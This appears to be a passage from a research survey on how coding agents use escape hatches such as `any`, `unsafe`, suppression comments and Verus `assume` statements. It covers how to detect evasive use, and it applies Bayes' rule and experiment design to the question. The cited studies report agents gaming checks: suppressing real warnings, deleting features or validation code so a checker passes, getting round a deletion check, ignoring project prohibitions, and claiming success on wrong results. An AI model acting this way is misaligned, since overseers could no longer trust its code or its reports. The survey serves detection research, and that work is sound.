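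A proof can be honest and complete but still worthless if the specification contradicts itself. Strelbytska and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to prove that a protocol for electing a leader in a cluster of computers never lets two computers lead in the same term. The agent claimed that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, which reviewed such claims, found that the first step was impossible because, in a cluster of three or more computers, the specification required one variable to have two different values at once.

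The proving agent then found a proof. The theorem holds for the protocol as written, but only because no computer in a cluster of two or more can ever become a candidate, so none is ever elected. A check for added assumptions would not have caught this, because there were none.

The episode also illustrates a problem with letting agents report that a task is impossible. Agents need that option because some statements are false, but they can also use it to avoid a hard proof. Strelbytska and colleagues still can't reliably tell a false statement from a true one that is too hard for the agent. Ye and colleagues accept a claim that a specification is impossible only if the agent proves the claim in Lean. This makes the option hard to abuse, but an agent that is right and can't find the proof gets no credit.

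### Assumptions in proofs by people

People who verify software also leave some facts unproved, and they usually try to confine these to the boundary with code that the verifier can't examine. Rust programmers similarly use `unsafe` to call C libraries. Readers can use a short public list of these assumptions to see what the proof depends on.

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) verified a doubly linked list in Verus. Rust's reference manual uses the same structure to explain why unsafe code exists. Their version keeps its nodes in an array and refers to them by position. The handwritten proof covered 16 functions and contained 9 `assume` statements and 3 unproved lemmas.

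Those assumptions were about the list itself, not a boundary. They covered much of what a full proof would have to establish, such as whether every node is still reachable after a change. The researchers wrote this version to learn Verus and deliberately kept its specification weak, so it is weak evidence of how experts work. But people evidently assume facts for convenience too, and here they said so openly.

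Antoneac and colleagues then had Claude write a proof with a much stronger specification. The proof began with 75 `assume` statements. Over three rounds, new lemmas and more explicit bookkeeping removed 17, then 44, then 3. The remaining 11 all concerned the unproved connection between the chain of nodes and the abstract sequence it represents. Claude reasoned for hours at a time, and the researchers had to point out parts of the proof it had left out.

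They turned this experience into a set of written instructions for agents. An agent must not weaken a specification to get it through the verifier. Where the code depends on raw pointers or on a library that Verus can't examine, it should mark a trusted boundary and document it. Six runs with these instructions gave the following results:

| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines of code |
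|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array positions | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array positions | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Array positions | Claude 4.8, first run | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Array positions | Claude 4.8, second run | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 |

The instructions asked for few assumptions but allowed temporary ones, so the 46 that Codex left are closer to unfinished work than to evasion. When a task allows some assumptions without specifying which, a reviewer has to judge each one, as with ordinary code.

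The location of an assumption matters at least as much as the number of assumptions. The proof for the standard library's list has no `assume` statements, but it assumes that every operation that touches a pointer is correct. This boundary is defensible because the list's code belongs to the library, although the proof can't reveal a bug in that code. In the array version, Claude 4.6 assumed that the function that joins two nodes is correct. That function is ordinary code at the center of the list, so there is no similar boundary to justify the assumption.

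The two proofs by Claude 4.8 have no assumptions, but they guarantee different things. The first mostly specifies which nodes are in the list and which come first and last, while the second specifies the exact order of the nodes after each operation.

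## Can human baselines separate legitimate from evasive use?

An escape hatch in ordinary code is rarely as easy to judge as a forbidden assumption in a proof. An evaluator has to estimate whether it is legitimate or evasive, and human baselines alone aren't enough to decide. They show how common certain features are in human code, but nobody has measured how common those features are in evasive code. Tests that compile or run the program work better, and they don't need a human baseline.

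### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Most of the available figures don't address how evasive uses of an escape hatch differ from legitimate ones, which is a separate question from whether agents' code differs from people's. For example, Lee and colleagues found that agents add more `any` than people do, but a reviewer can't tell from this which uses hide a fault.

An agent can differ from people without evading anything. In Pohle's experiment, the agents left more than four times as many suppressions per line as the Python developers that Hu and colleagues studied, but nearly all of the agents' suppressions were necessary. An agent could also add `any` as often as people do, but only on lines that crash. A classifier trained to tell agents from people would probably flag the harmless suppressions in Pohle's experiment and miss these uses of `any`.

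### No labeled collection for ordinary code

Comparing evasive escape hatches with legitimate ones requires a collection that contains both, with each hatch labeled. No published study appears to have labeled the hatches in agents' ordinary code this way. The incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected are all failures, so they include no legitimate hatches for comparison. Ye and colleagues use an AI judge to sort suspicious definitions into legitimate ones and cheats, but only in Lean proofs.

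Three studies come close to separating legitimate from evasive use. Pohle sorted suppressions into necessary and avoidable ones, but the task allowed agents to suppress errors they could not fix safely.

The agents in *CodeCureAgent* worked on 1,000 warnings about Java code and dismissed 304 as false positives. One of the researchers checked 100 of these dismissals and agreed with 81. The agents were supposed to fix correct warnings, so each of the other 19 suppressions would be evasive as defined here if its warning pointed to a fault. Many of those warnings probably didn't, since 88% of the 1,000 were about code smells.

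*LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos and colleagues, 2025) describes NullRepair, a system for repairing the Java counterpart of the name-badge error. If a language model classifies an error as a false positive, NullRepair inserts a cast that does the same job as TypeScript's exclamation mark. The published figures for 75 errors imply that the model classified 39 as false positives and was wrong about 6. Karimipour and colleagues inferred the right answers from reviewers' comments, and in some cases the reviewers were unsure.

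Neither of the last two studies checked whether the wrong suppressions looked different from the right ones, for instance in their comments or in how much code they covered.

### Signals from human code

The human studies suggest six features that an evaluator could look at. The third column of the table is conjecture.

| Signal | In human code | Expected if the use is evasive | Tested on agents? |
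|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Median of 7.2 `any` per 1,000 lines of TypeScript; 1.1 suppressions per 1,000 lines of Python | More hatches, especially right after a check has failed | Agents add more `any`, but nobody has linked this to evasion |
| Purpose | Much `unsafe` connects Rust to other languages; many suppressions concern coding conventions | The hatch silences the very error that the task named | Bun's audit sorted `unsafe` by cause, but not by legitimacy |
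| Scope | About 1 suppression in 18 covers a whole file; the median unsafe block is small | Unclear | No |
| Containment | Most surveyed Rust developers had put unsafe code behind a safe interface | No run-time check near the hatch, and the exempted value travels further | No |
| Stated reason | 16 of 26 interviewed Rust developers write SAFETY comments; many commits don't explain their suppressions | No reason, a false one or a long excuse | Only with faulty tests, where agents clearly explained the conflict in 142 of 467 cheating attempts |
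| Real warning hidden | About half of the suppressions in ten Python projects hid no warning | The hatch hides a correct warning | In part: 19 of 100 checked dismissals in *CodeCureAgent* were wrong, and 6 of 39 in NullRepair |

Evasive escape hatches could be wide or narrow in scope. An agent that is only trying to make the build pass might silence a whole file with one comment, since that suppresses many errors at once. But the assertion in patch three is a single character. Until somebody measures the scope of evasive hatches, a rule that flags wide ones might catch mostly legitimate use.

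The most useful way to judge why an escape hatch was used is to compare it with the task. Studies of existing human code are little help here because, apart from those of student projects, they rarely recorded the task.

Whether the hatch hides a real warning is most of the definition of evasive use, so it is hardly a separate signal. It is also the hardest of the six to establish. But an evaluator can easily rule out a hatch that hid nothing when the agent added it, because it can't have made a check pass.

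### From a signal to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the effect that a signal should have on an evaluator's estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of evasive to legitimate hatches before anyone looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio is the share of evasive hatches that show the signal divided by the share of legitimate hatches that show it. The posterior odds are the ratio of evasive to legitimate hatches among those that show the signal.

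Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 hatches, 30 are evasive. A rule catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Legitimate | about 146 | about 824 | 970 |

The rule raises about 170 alarms, and 24 are right, so its precision is 14%. The formula gives the same result:

(30 / 970) × (0.80 / 0.15) = 0.165

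That is about one evasive hatch for every six legitimate ones.

If the rule flagged only 1% of the legitimate hatches, it would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 146, and its precision would be 71%. Catching more of the evasive hatches would help much less. A rule that caught all 30 but still flagged 15% of the legitimate ones would have a precision of only 17%.

The original rule's precision also depends on the prior. It would be 70% if 300 of the 1,000 hatches were evasive, and every alarm would be false if none were. In the experiments with faulty tests, the cheating rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model and its instructions, so an evaluator can't use one prior for all agents.

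Human data can supply at most part of this calculation. About 5.6% of the suppressions in Hu and colleagues' ten projects covered a whole file. If nearly all the suppressions in those projects were legitimate, and agents' legitimate suppressions were similar, 5.6% would be a fair estimate of the likelihood ratio's denominator. We would still need the numerator, which is the share of evasive suppressions that cover a whole file. The ratio would be 5 if that share were 28%, but about 0.4 if it were 2%, which would make a file-wide suppression evidence against evasion.

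An evaluator might do better by combining several weak signals, but the gain is smaller when the signals overlap, as they often do. Likelihood ratios multiply if the signals are independent among evasive hatches and also among legitimate ones. Two independent signals as good as the rule in the example would raise the probability from 3% to 47%. But a developer who silences a whole file may also tend to leave out the explanation, and if the two always went together, the second signal would add no information.

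### Tests that need no human baseline

An evaluator with a working copy of the project can test an escape hatch directly. The easiest way is to delete the comment or the exclamation mark, or replace `any` with `unknown`, and run the checker again. If the error named in the task comes back, the hatch was silencing it, but the evaluator still has to find out whether that error was a false positive.

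In the name-badge example, deleting the exclamation mark brings back the same error in patches two and three. Making the last name required in the type distinguishes them, because only patch three has a call that omits it (the one for "Plato").

Another test is whether checked code could do the same job, as it could for the 28 pieces of unsafe code that Momeu and Sen's agents replaced. But an avoidable escape hatch is not necessarily evasive. The guard from patch one could replace the assertion in patch two or patch three, but the assertion was evasive only in patch three.

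Code that passes a checker can also contain a fault. Karimipour and colleagues describe a Java method that returned null when it found no matching channel. The checker reported an error because the method's type didn't allow null. mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, fixed the error without an escape hatch by making the method throw an exception instead. But the code that adds channels relied on getting null to know when to create a new one, so after the patch it could no longer create channels.

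Running the program can expose such patches. Across 12 Java projects, mini-SWE-agent removed 78% of the 1,119 null errors and NullRepair removed 63%. With all the selected patches applied, 1,233 of the projects' 15,003 unit tests failed for mini-SWE-agent and 35 failed for NullRepair. About half of mini-SWE-agent's failures were in one project, but its patches broke tests in eight of the twelve.

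A targeted run uses the inputs that the check guarded against. The evaluator has to start from inputs the program can receive. Calling `badge` directly with a guest who has no last name crashes it under both patch two and patch three, because the function is the same in both. If the evaluator instead submits the registration form without a last name, the form rejects the submission in patch two. In patch three, the program crashes when it reaches the call with "Plato".

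The crash also has to come from the value that the escape hatch exempted from checking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, runs solutions on tests the agent has not seen. An honest solution can fail such a test by mishandling an unusual case, so a person reviews the flagged solutions before any count as cheating.

A run covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, use static analysis to cover a whole range of inputs at once. One of their examples comes from an Android audio driver. In condensed form:

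```c
int items[16];
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;    // value is a 64-bit number
int n = value;                     // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];           // can write past the end
```

An analyser correctly warned about the last line, though the warning looks like a false positive because the guard seems to limit `n` to 16. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the guard and becomes 17 when the program shortens it to 32 bits. An earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both missed this bug. Someone who suppressed the warning with the comment "the guard above limits the index" would have given a plausible but wrong reason.

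In Li, Zhou and colleagues' method, a language model writes a small program that sets up the code around a warning, and the analyser Frama-C determines whether the error can occur in that program. They tried this on 200 kernel-driver warnings, including 40 confirmed bugs. Depending on the model, the method dismissed 49% to 64% of the false positives and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Forty bugs are too few to show that the method never dismisses a real bug, because a method that dismisses 7% of them would still dismiss none in a sample that size about one time in twenty.

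The setup can also hide the bug. If the model assumes that `value` lies between 0 and 16, Frama-C correctly finds no error, but only for those values. A test of the name badge would miss the bug in the same way if every guest in it had a last name. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict how the model can set up the inputs, and they check the small program before accepting a result.

The last test is whether the task allowed the escape hatch. Strelbytska and colleagues reject only assumptions that were not already in the proof task. In ordinary code, permission can also come from the instructions, a style guide or a maintainer's reply.

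| Test | Patch one: guard | Patch two: assertion, every caller gives a last name | Patch three: assertion, one caller doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hatch | Nothing to remove | The error returns | The error returns |
| Use checked code instead | Already does | Possible | Possible |
| Run the real callers | No crash | No crash | Crash |
| Compare with the task | No exception needed | No exception needed, because the code is right | Needs an exception, and the task gave none |

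Running the real callers distinguishes patch two from patch three, and what the crash means then depends on the task. Neither result depends on how often people write non-null assertions (`!`).

### What a baseline is good for

These tests take time and a working build, so a team with thousands of hatches has to choose where to start. A human baseline can help with that even if its precision is low. In the invented example, reviewers who read the 170 flagged hatches would find 24 of the 30 evasive ones, compared with about five if they read 170 hatches chosen at random. A precision of 14% is too low for rejecting patches automatically or accusing an agent of evasion, but it is good enough for deciding which hatches to review first.

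A team can also use a human baseline to estimate how many false alarms a rule will raise, by running the rule on code from before coding agents existed before using it on agents. If the rule flags 15% of the escape hatches in that code, the team should expect about 150 flags per 1,000 hatches from an agent that evades nothing, provided the agent's legitimate hatches resemble people's. Some of the human hatches will also hide real faults, so the true share of false alarms could differ somewhat.

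The team should not treat any excess over the human figure as evasion. In the invented example, the rule flags 17% of all hatches, and would flag 15% if none were evasive. An agent that never evades but writes slightly wider suppressions than people do could also reach 17%.

### An experiment to measure accuracy

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, provides a template for measuring how well such rules work. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, left another five pull requests correct, and had three models work on each one five times in every setup. The scoring rules for each defect were ready before the pull request was opened, and Wynter confirmed that they found the defect in the changed code but not in the original. (Wynter's company makes the checker that the study evaluates, but the template works without it.)

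For escape hatches, each task should come in two versions that differ in one fact, as patches two and three do. The agent edits the same function in both, but every caller supplies the value in one version and a caller omits it in the other. The researchers then know which assertions hide a fault without judging the agent's reasoning. They also need tasks where a hatch is the best solution, such as a call to a C library. Otherwise the experiment may produce too few legitimate hatches to measure false alarms.

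The scoring has to cover faults that an agent hides without using an escape hatch. In Wynter's study, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone got rid of the planted defects in 100 of 125 runs, but in 44 of those it did so by removing the feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. A search for escape hatches would miss those runs.

The researchers should also build and run every patch. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the checker's findings in 125 runs, and Wynter's scorer counted 107 of those runs as repaired when it only inspected the code. The count fell to 86 once the code also had to compile and keep its feature.

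The labels should record what the agent did separately from how the code turned out. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as cheating, even if the agent's solution was correct, so its cheating rates are higher than they would be if it counted only bad outcomes. It also has a middle category for solutions that nobody can fully verify but that show no sign of being tailored to the tests. An experiment on escape hatches would need a similar category for cases where neither the callers nor the task shows whether the use was legitimate or evasive.

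Reviewers who don't know who wrote the patch should label the cases that the scoring rules can't decide, but they may often disagree. When Karimipour and colleagues had three senior developers rate whether patches were acceptable, the developers' initial Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for three engineers who reviewed generated records of coding sessions for cheating. Reviewers may find it easier to agree on whether an agent cheated than on whether a patch is acceptable.

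The reviewers should also label a random sample of the hatches that the rule did not flag. Without that sample, the researchers can't estimate how many evasive hatches the rule missed.

The researchers would need roughly 60 evasive hatches to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points. If 3% of hatches were evasive, they would have to collect about 2,000 hatches to get that many, so it makes sense to design tasks that tempt agents to evade more often. Precision measured on such tasks would overstate precision in everyday work, and the researchers would have to recalculate it using a realistic share of evasive hatches. A sample of 300 legitimate hatches would be enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 15%.

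These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and five runs on the same task are not. Wynter based the main statistical tests on the 25 pull requests instead of the 125 runs. An experiment on escape hatches would also need many different tasks, and researchers should test each rule on tasks and models they did not use to design it.

Finally, people should do the same tasks as the agents, under the same instructions. The researchers could then compare how often a rule flags legitimate escape hatches in people's code and in agents' code. If the two rates are close, evaluators can use counts from human code to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Otherwise, they will need a baseline built from agents' own legitimate escape hatches.

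## Where the comparison with human code breaks down

There are several reasons to expect people's legitimate escape hatches to differ from agents'. Some are gaps in the human data that researchers could fill. Others come from how agents work, so more data about people would not remove them.

### Human code that survived

The human studies mostly counted escape hatches in code that projects had kept, and developers change a lot of code before it reaches that point. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined log statements, the lines that make a program record what it is doing. When a human pull request changed logging, a later commit revised it again 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for agents' pull requests.

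Suppose developers write 100 suppressions, 20 of them evasive, and reviewers remove 15 of the evasive ones and nothing else. The finished code has 85 suppressions, of which 5 (6%) are evasive. If that 6% is the human baseline and 20% of the suppressions in an agent's unreviewed pull requests are evasive, the agent seems to evade more than three times as often as people, although both wrote evasive suppressions at the same rate.

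The timing of the count matters even more for agents, because projects remove agents' code sooner. Pham and Ghaleb found that later commits removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.1% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Pham and Ghaleb attribute this partly to agents doing more work on tests and documentation, which change often.

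Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing escape hatches at the same stage, such as when the author first submits them. Hu and colleagues' histories of individual suppressions show this is feasible, although commit histories still omit attempts that a programmer deletes before the first commit.

The lack of labels for evasive use is harder to fix. A researcher could rebuild an old project to find out whether a particular suppression hid a fault. But whether the suppression was evasive also depends on the task, and developers often agree on tasks in meetings or chats that nobody records. Human evasion certainly exists, but without labeled examples we can't say whether it resembles evasion by agents.

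### Matching by project, size and task

Bogner and Merkel measured `any` per 1,000 lines across whole projects, while studies of agents usually look at single changes. A 100-line pull request with one `any` has a rate of 10 per 1,000 lines, which is higher than the median human project's 7.2. Small changes therefore tend to have either no `any` at all or a higher rate than a typical project.

Ouatiti and colleagues compared agents with people inside the same projects. They started from AIDev, the dataset that Lee and colleagues used, and kept repositories that had at least 500 stars, 10 agent pull requests and 10 human ones, and that were mainly in Python, Java, JavaScript or TypeScript. This gave them 4,550 agent and 3,276 human pull requests from 81 repositories. They then dropped four repositories in which neither group had changed any logging. For each of the other 77, they calculated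 one value for agents and one for people and combined the two:

score = agent value / (agent value + human value)

A score of 0.5 means agents and people did the same. Each repository counts once, so a project with thousands of pull requests can't dominate the result.

In 45 of the 77 repositories, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. But in the 67 repositories where both groups changed some logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 changed lines than people.

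Most of that second difference came from the size of the pull requests. Logging gets sparser as pull requests get larger, and the agents' pull requests that touched logging were smaller, with a median of 1,279 changed lines against about 2,770 for people. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups' median logging densities were almost the same (1.64 and 1.59). The size gap doesn't show in the overall medians in AIDev, where agents' and people's pull requests are about equally long. Size could affect the comparison of `any` in a similar way.

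Matching agent and human code by repository keeps the language, house style and reviewers roughly constant, but the tasks can still differ. Ouatiti and colleagues suspect that developers give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) used stricter matching to study how often reviewers point to existing code outside a change. One analysis compared only human-reviewed pull requests from the same repository and month, and adjusted for their size, but it did not match tasks either. Sorting pull requests into bug fixes and new features would help a little, but a developer may give one bug to an agent and keep another for reasons that no dataset records. Assigning tasks to people and agents at random would solve this, but the study would have to be much smaller.

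### Reasons that cost nothing to write

A good SAFETY comment from a programmer is a sign of care because writing one usually means looking up what the unsafe function requires. A language model can write a fluent reason without opening the relevant files, and in the Bun port, long explanations accompanied workarounds.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents describe their changes accurately, using 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev. Each description was scored on how well it matched the size of the change, the types of file changed and the kind of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. In a sample that people had labeled, this scoring identified only 55% of the mismatches, so the true share is probably higher.

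People also sorted 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions by type of fault. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change that the pull request did not contain. Some of these pull requests may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and work-in-progress markers.

That study has no human group, but two others do, and in those, agents' descriptions matched their changes about as well as people's did. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), while agents' summaries of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), agents' descriptions were at least as similar to their diffs as people's were.

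These scores can't show whether a reason is true. A commit message describes the change itself, while the reason for a suppression is usually a claim about code elsewhere. In the name-badge example, the comment "every caller supplies a last name" is true in patch two and false in patch three, but it fits both diffs equally well.

Tools that require a reason for a suppression have the same weakness. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, a rule for code written by AI assistants, reports every suppression without a matching entry in a list at the top of the file, but it matches entries only by the name of the silenced rule. According to the error message for a missing entry, a person must also approve the suppression, but the linter can't check whether anyone did. thailint's documentation describes such suppressions as frequent among AI assistants but gives no data.

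A written reason still helps a reviewer see where to look. A reviewer who reads the comment "every caller supplies a last name" can check the callers and the registration form. An evaluator should give credit only for what that check finds, not for the comment itself.

### Rewards for passing the check

The first part of the argument about incentives is that training rewards agents for code that runs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that such training in effect teaches agents that "execution success equals task success". In its tests with business software, the agent almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. The tests did not establish that training caused this.

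People also have to maintain the code they write. A developer who hides a crash may get the bug report next month, long after an agent's session would have ended. Ouatiti and colleagues found that people made 72.5% of the later changes to log statements in agents' pull requests, so people do much of the cleanup after agents. That finding doesn't show that developers are less likely to evade a check when they expect to maintain the code.

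There are measurements of how strongly models respond to a checker. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had three models write Python programs while a security analyser examined each new line. When it raised an alert, the researchers' software deleted the flagged code, gave the alert to the model and let it continue. One set of tasks required a server that other machines could reach, which the analyser has a rule against:

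```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")     # the task requires this, but it raises an alert
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")   # no alert, but other machines can't connect
```

Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task first, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Developers tend to ignore false alarms, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

A developer who understood this task could legitimately have suppressed the alert. The models instead broke the program without using an escape hatch. An agent that suppresses fewer warnings than people do may therefore be writing worse code.

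Removing alerts also did little for security. On tasks chosen because they tend to raise alerts, the methods that used an analyser significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts in all 12 comparisons. When a separate AI judge assessed security, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12. Lunghi and colleagues tested three models, two of them from the old Qwen2.5 family, on writing single programs, and did not test full agents.

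Newer agents can be overeager too. Wynter asked agents to review five correct pull requests and fix any problems these had introduced. In 75 runs, the agents edited the code 61 times and removed the new feature another 5 times. Wynter thinks the agents took the instruction as a sign that problems existed.

People also have reasons to satisfy a checker, such as deadlines and course grades. Neither experiment gave people the same instructions as the agents, so the size of the difference between them is unknown.

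### When a rule closes one route

Banning one escape hatch may only change the form that evasion takes. Some of the shift is intended, since the typescript-eslint rule against `any` suggests replacing it with the safer `unknown`, and typescript-eslint recommends suppression comments for the special cases that still need `any`. A project that adopts the rule may end up with fewer `any` types and more suppressions even if everyone follows this advice. It may also have more type assertions, which can hide the same faults.

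The closest experimental evidence on displacement concerns deleted features. Wynter gave agents findings from a checker that could also report when an agent had removed a file the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with and without this deletion check, and later built the apparent repairs and inspected them. The totals for the three models are:

| Outcome | Deletion check off | Deletion check on |
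|---|---|---|
| Repaired, builds and keeps the feature | 260 | 315 |
| Seemed repaired, but failed the later inspection | 29 | 35 |
| Feature removed | 65 | 9 |
| Defect still there | 21 | 16 |
| Total runs | 375 | 375 |

With the deletion check, good repairs increased by 55, nearly as much as removals fell. The second row grew a little, but the share of apparent repairs that failed inspection stayed at 10%. If the check had merely pushed agents into less visible shortcuts, the second row should have grown sharply.

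Some agents got around the check. In two Python pull requests, a file broke a rule about which parts of the program may import which. In several runs, the agent kept the file but deleted the validation code the pull request had added. The deletion check did not report this because it looks only for missing or emptied files.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) also found that pressure on one measure did no visible harm elsewhere. Four models received reports on the complexity and test coverage of their code while they worked. They wrote simpler code, with no detectable effect on how well it passed tests they had not seen.

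Many projects instead rely on rules written in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, that the agent loads at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned rules from such files into small scripts and ran them on commits that agents had made while the rules applied. Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 rules in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

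These figures are rough. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and when Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the scripts, only 67 tested the rule correctly. An agent may also comply with a rule only because it would have written the code that way anyway.

Agents did worse at following outright prohibitions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects' policies about AI contributions. Rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, had some effect. Without a reminder, no agent obeyed a rule to refuse the task or hand it over to a person, and agents opened the policy file only 12 times in 347 such runs. Quoting the prohibition in the prompt raised refusals to 10% for one agent and left the other three at zero. Agents may follow a ban on `any` more often, because they can obey it and still finish the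 task.

An automatic check that reports the exact violation seems more dependable than a sentence in an instruction file. Evaluators still have to look for other escape hatches, because a count of only the banned one would show an improvement even if agents had switched to another.

### Baselines that go out of date

Human code written before coding agents is free of their influence, but it gets older every year, and human habits change even without agents. For example, the share of Rust crates with unsafe code fell between 2018 and 2024.

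Recent code has the opposite problem, because agents may have written some of it. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, cite a survey that found traces of agents in 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects. Other agent-written code carries no trace. In Farrag's data, 53% of the review comments on agents' pull requests were on ones submitted from a developer's own account. Farrag identified these by signs such as the branch name or a signature in the description, but a developer can remove such signs. Farrag's human group is therefore strictly the group with no detected signs of an agent.

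A little hidden agent code can distort a comparison. Suppose that people really add 0.24 uses of `any` per pull request and agents add 2.16, as in Lee and colleagues' averages. If agents secretly wrote 10% of the "human" requests, the human average would appear to be

0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 2.16 = 0.43

and the agents' rate would look five times as high instead of nine.

A baseline for agents would go out of date even faster, because results differ between models. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested four wordings of one rule, which required a certain comment directly below the first line of each Python function. Depending on the wording, compliance ranged from 64% to 78% for Claude Opus 5 and from 17% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 5. In Wynter's study, the three models working alone removed the feature in 13, 31 and 44 of 125 runs, and the largest model did so most often.

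Changing the prompt can change an agent's habits even if the model stays the same. *CodeCureAgent* prompts its model to prefer suppressing a warning on a single line over suppressing it for a whole method or class. Narrow suppressions from this system reflect that instruction, so they aren't evidence that the agent considered each case carefully.

### Did agents inherit human habits?

There is still a reasonable case for the comparison, because language models learned to program largely from human code and their legitimate uses of escape hatches may resemble people's. Ouatiti and colleagues found a similar resemblance in logging. In a typical repository, agents' log messages were as long as people's, and in 58.4% of repositories, both groups put a similar share of their log statements in error-handling code. The match was poorer elsewhere. In about a third of the repositories, people put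 more log statements inside loops than agents did.

If escape hatches follow the same pattern, human code is a fair guide to how many false alarms a rule will raise. But the resemblance could make evasive use harder to recognize. A model may learn from human code that unsafe blocks come with SAFETY comments, and then write one whether or not the block is sound, without the checking that normally precedes such a comment.

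The resemblance may also come from the project the agent is working on rather than from training. Trivedi and Schmitt developed a method that could separate the two. They built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how many rules of the analyser SonarQube they break. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. They ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, ten times in each version of the repository. The agent solved the tasks equally well in both versions, but in the cleaner code it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

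A researcher could build pairs of codebases that differ only in how many `any` types or suppressions they contain. If agents added more of their own to the codebase that already had more, the project's existing code would be a better baseline for judging an agent's additions than a collection of code from all over GitHub.

### What better data could repair

Most of the faults in the human record can be fixed for new code. Researchers could record each escape hatch when the author submits it, along with the AI tools the author used and the task, which is lost for most older code. They could also compare changes of similar size in the same project. Agents could provisionally label the reason for each hatch. Pohle's agents already did something similar when they worded their comments differently for suppressed bugs and for valid code. People would have to check these labels, but that is easier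 than reconstructing a reason years later.

Collecting more human code would not resolve the problems of easily produced explanations, different rewards and displacement, because these concern how agents behave. Experiments can measure them, but each result holds only for the models, prompts and rules tested. Developers can also train or prompt an agent to produce whatever feature evaluators look for, after which evaluators can learn little from it. Direct tests of the code, such as running its real callers, are harder to get around.
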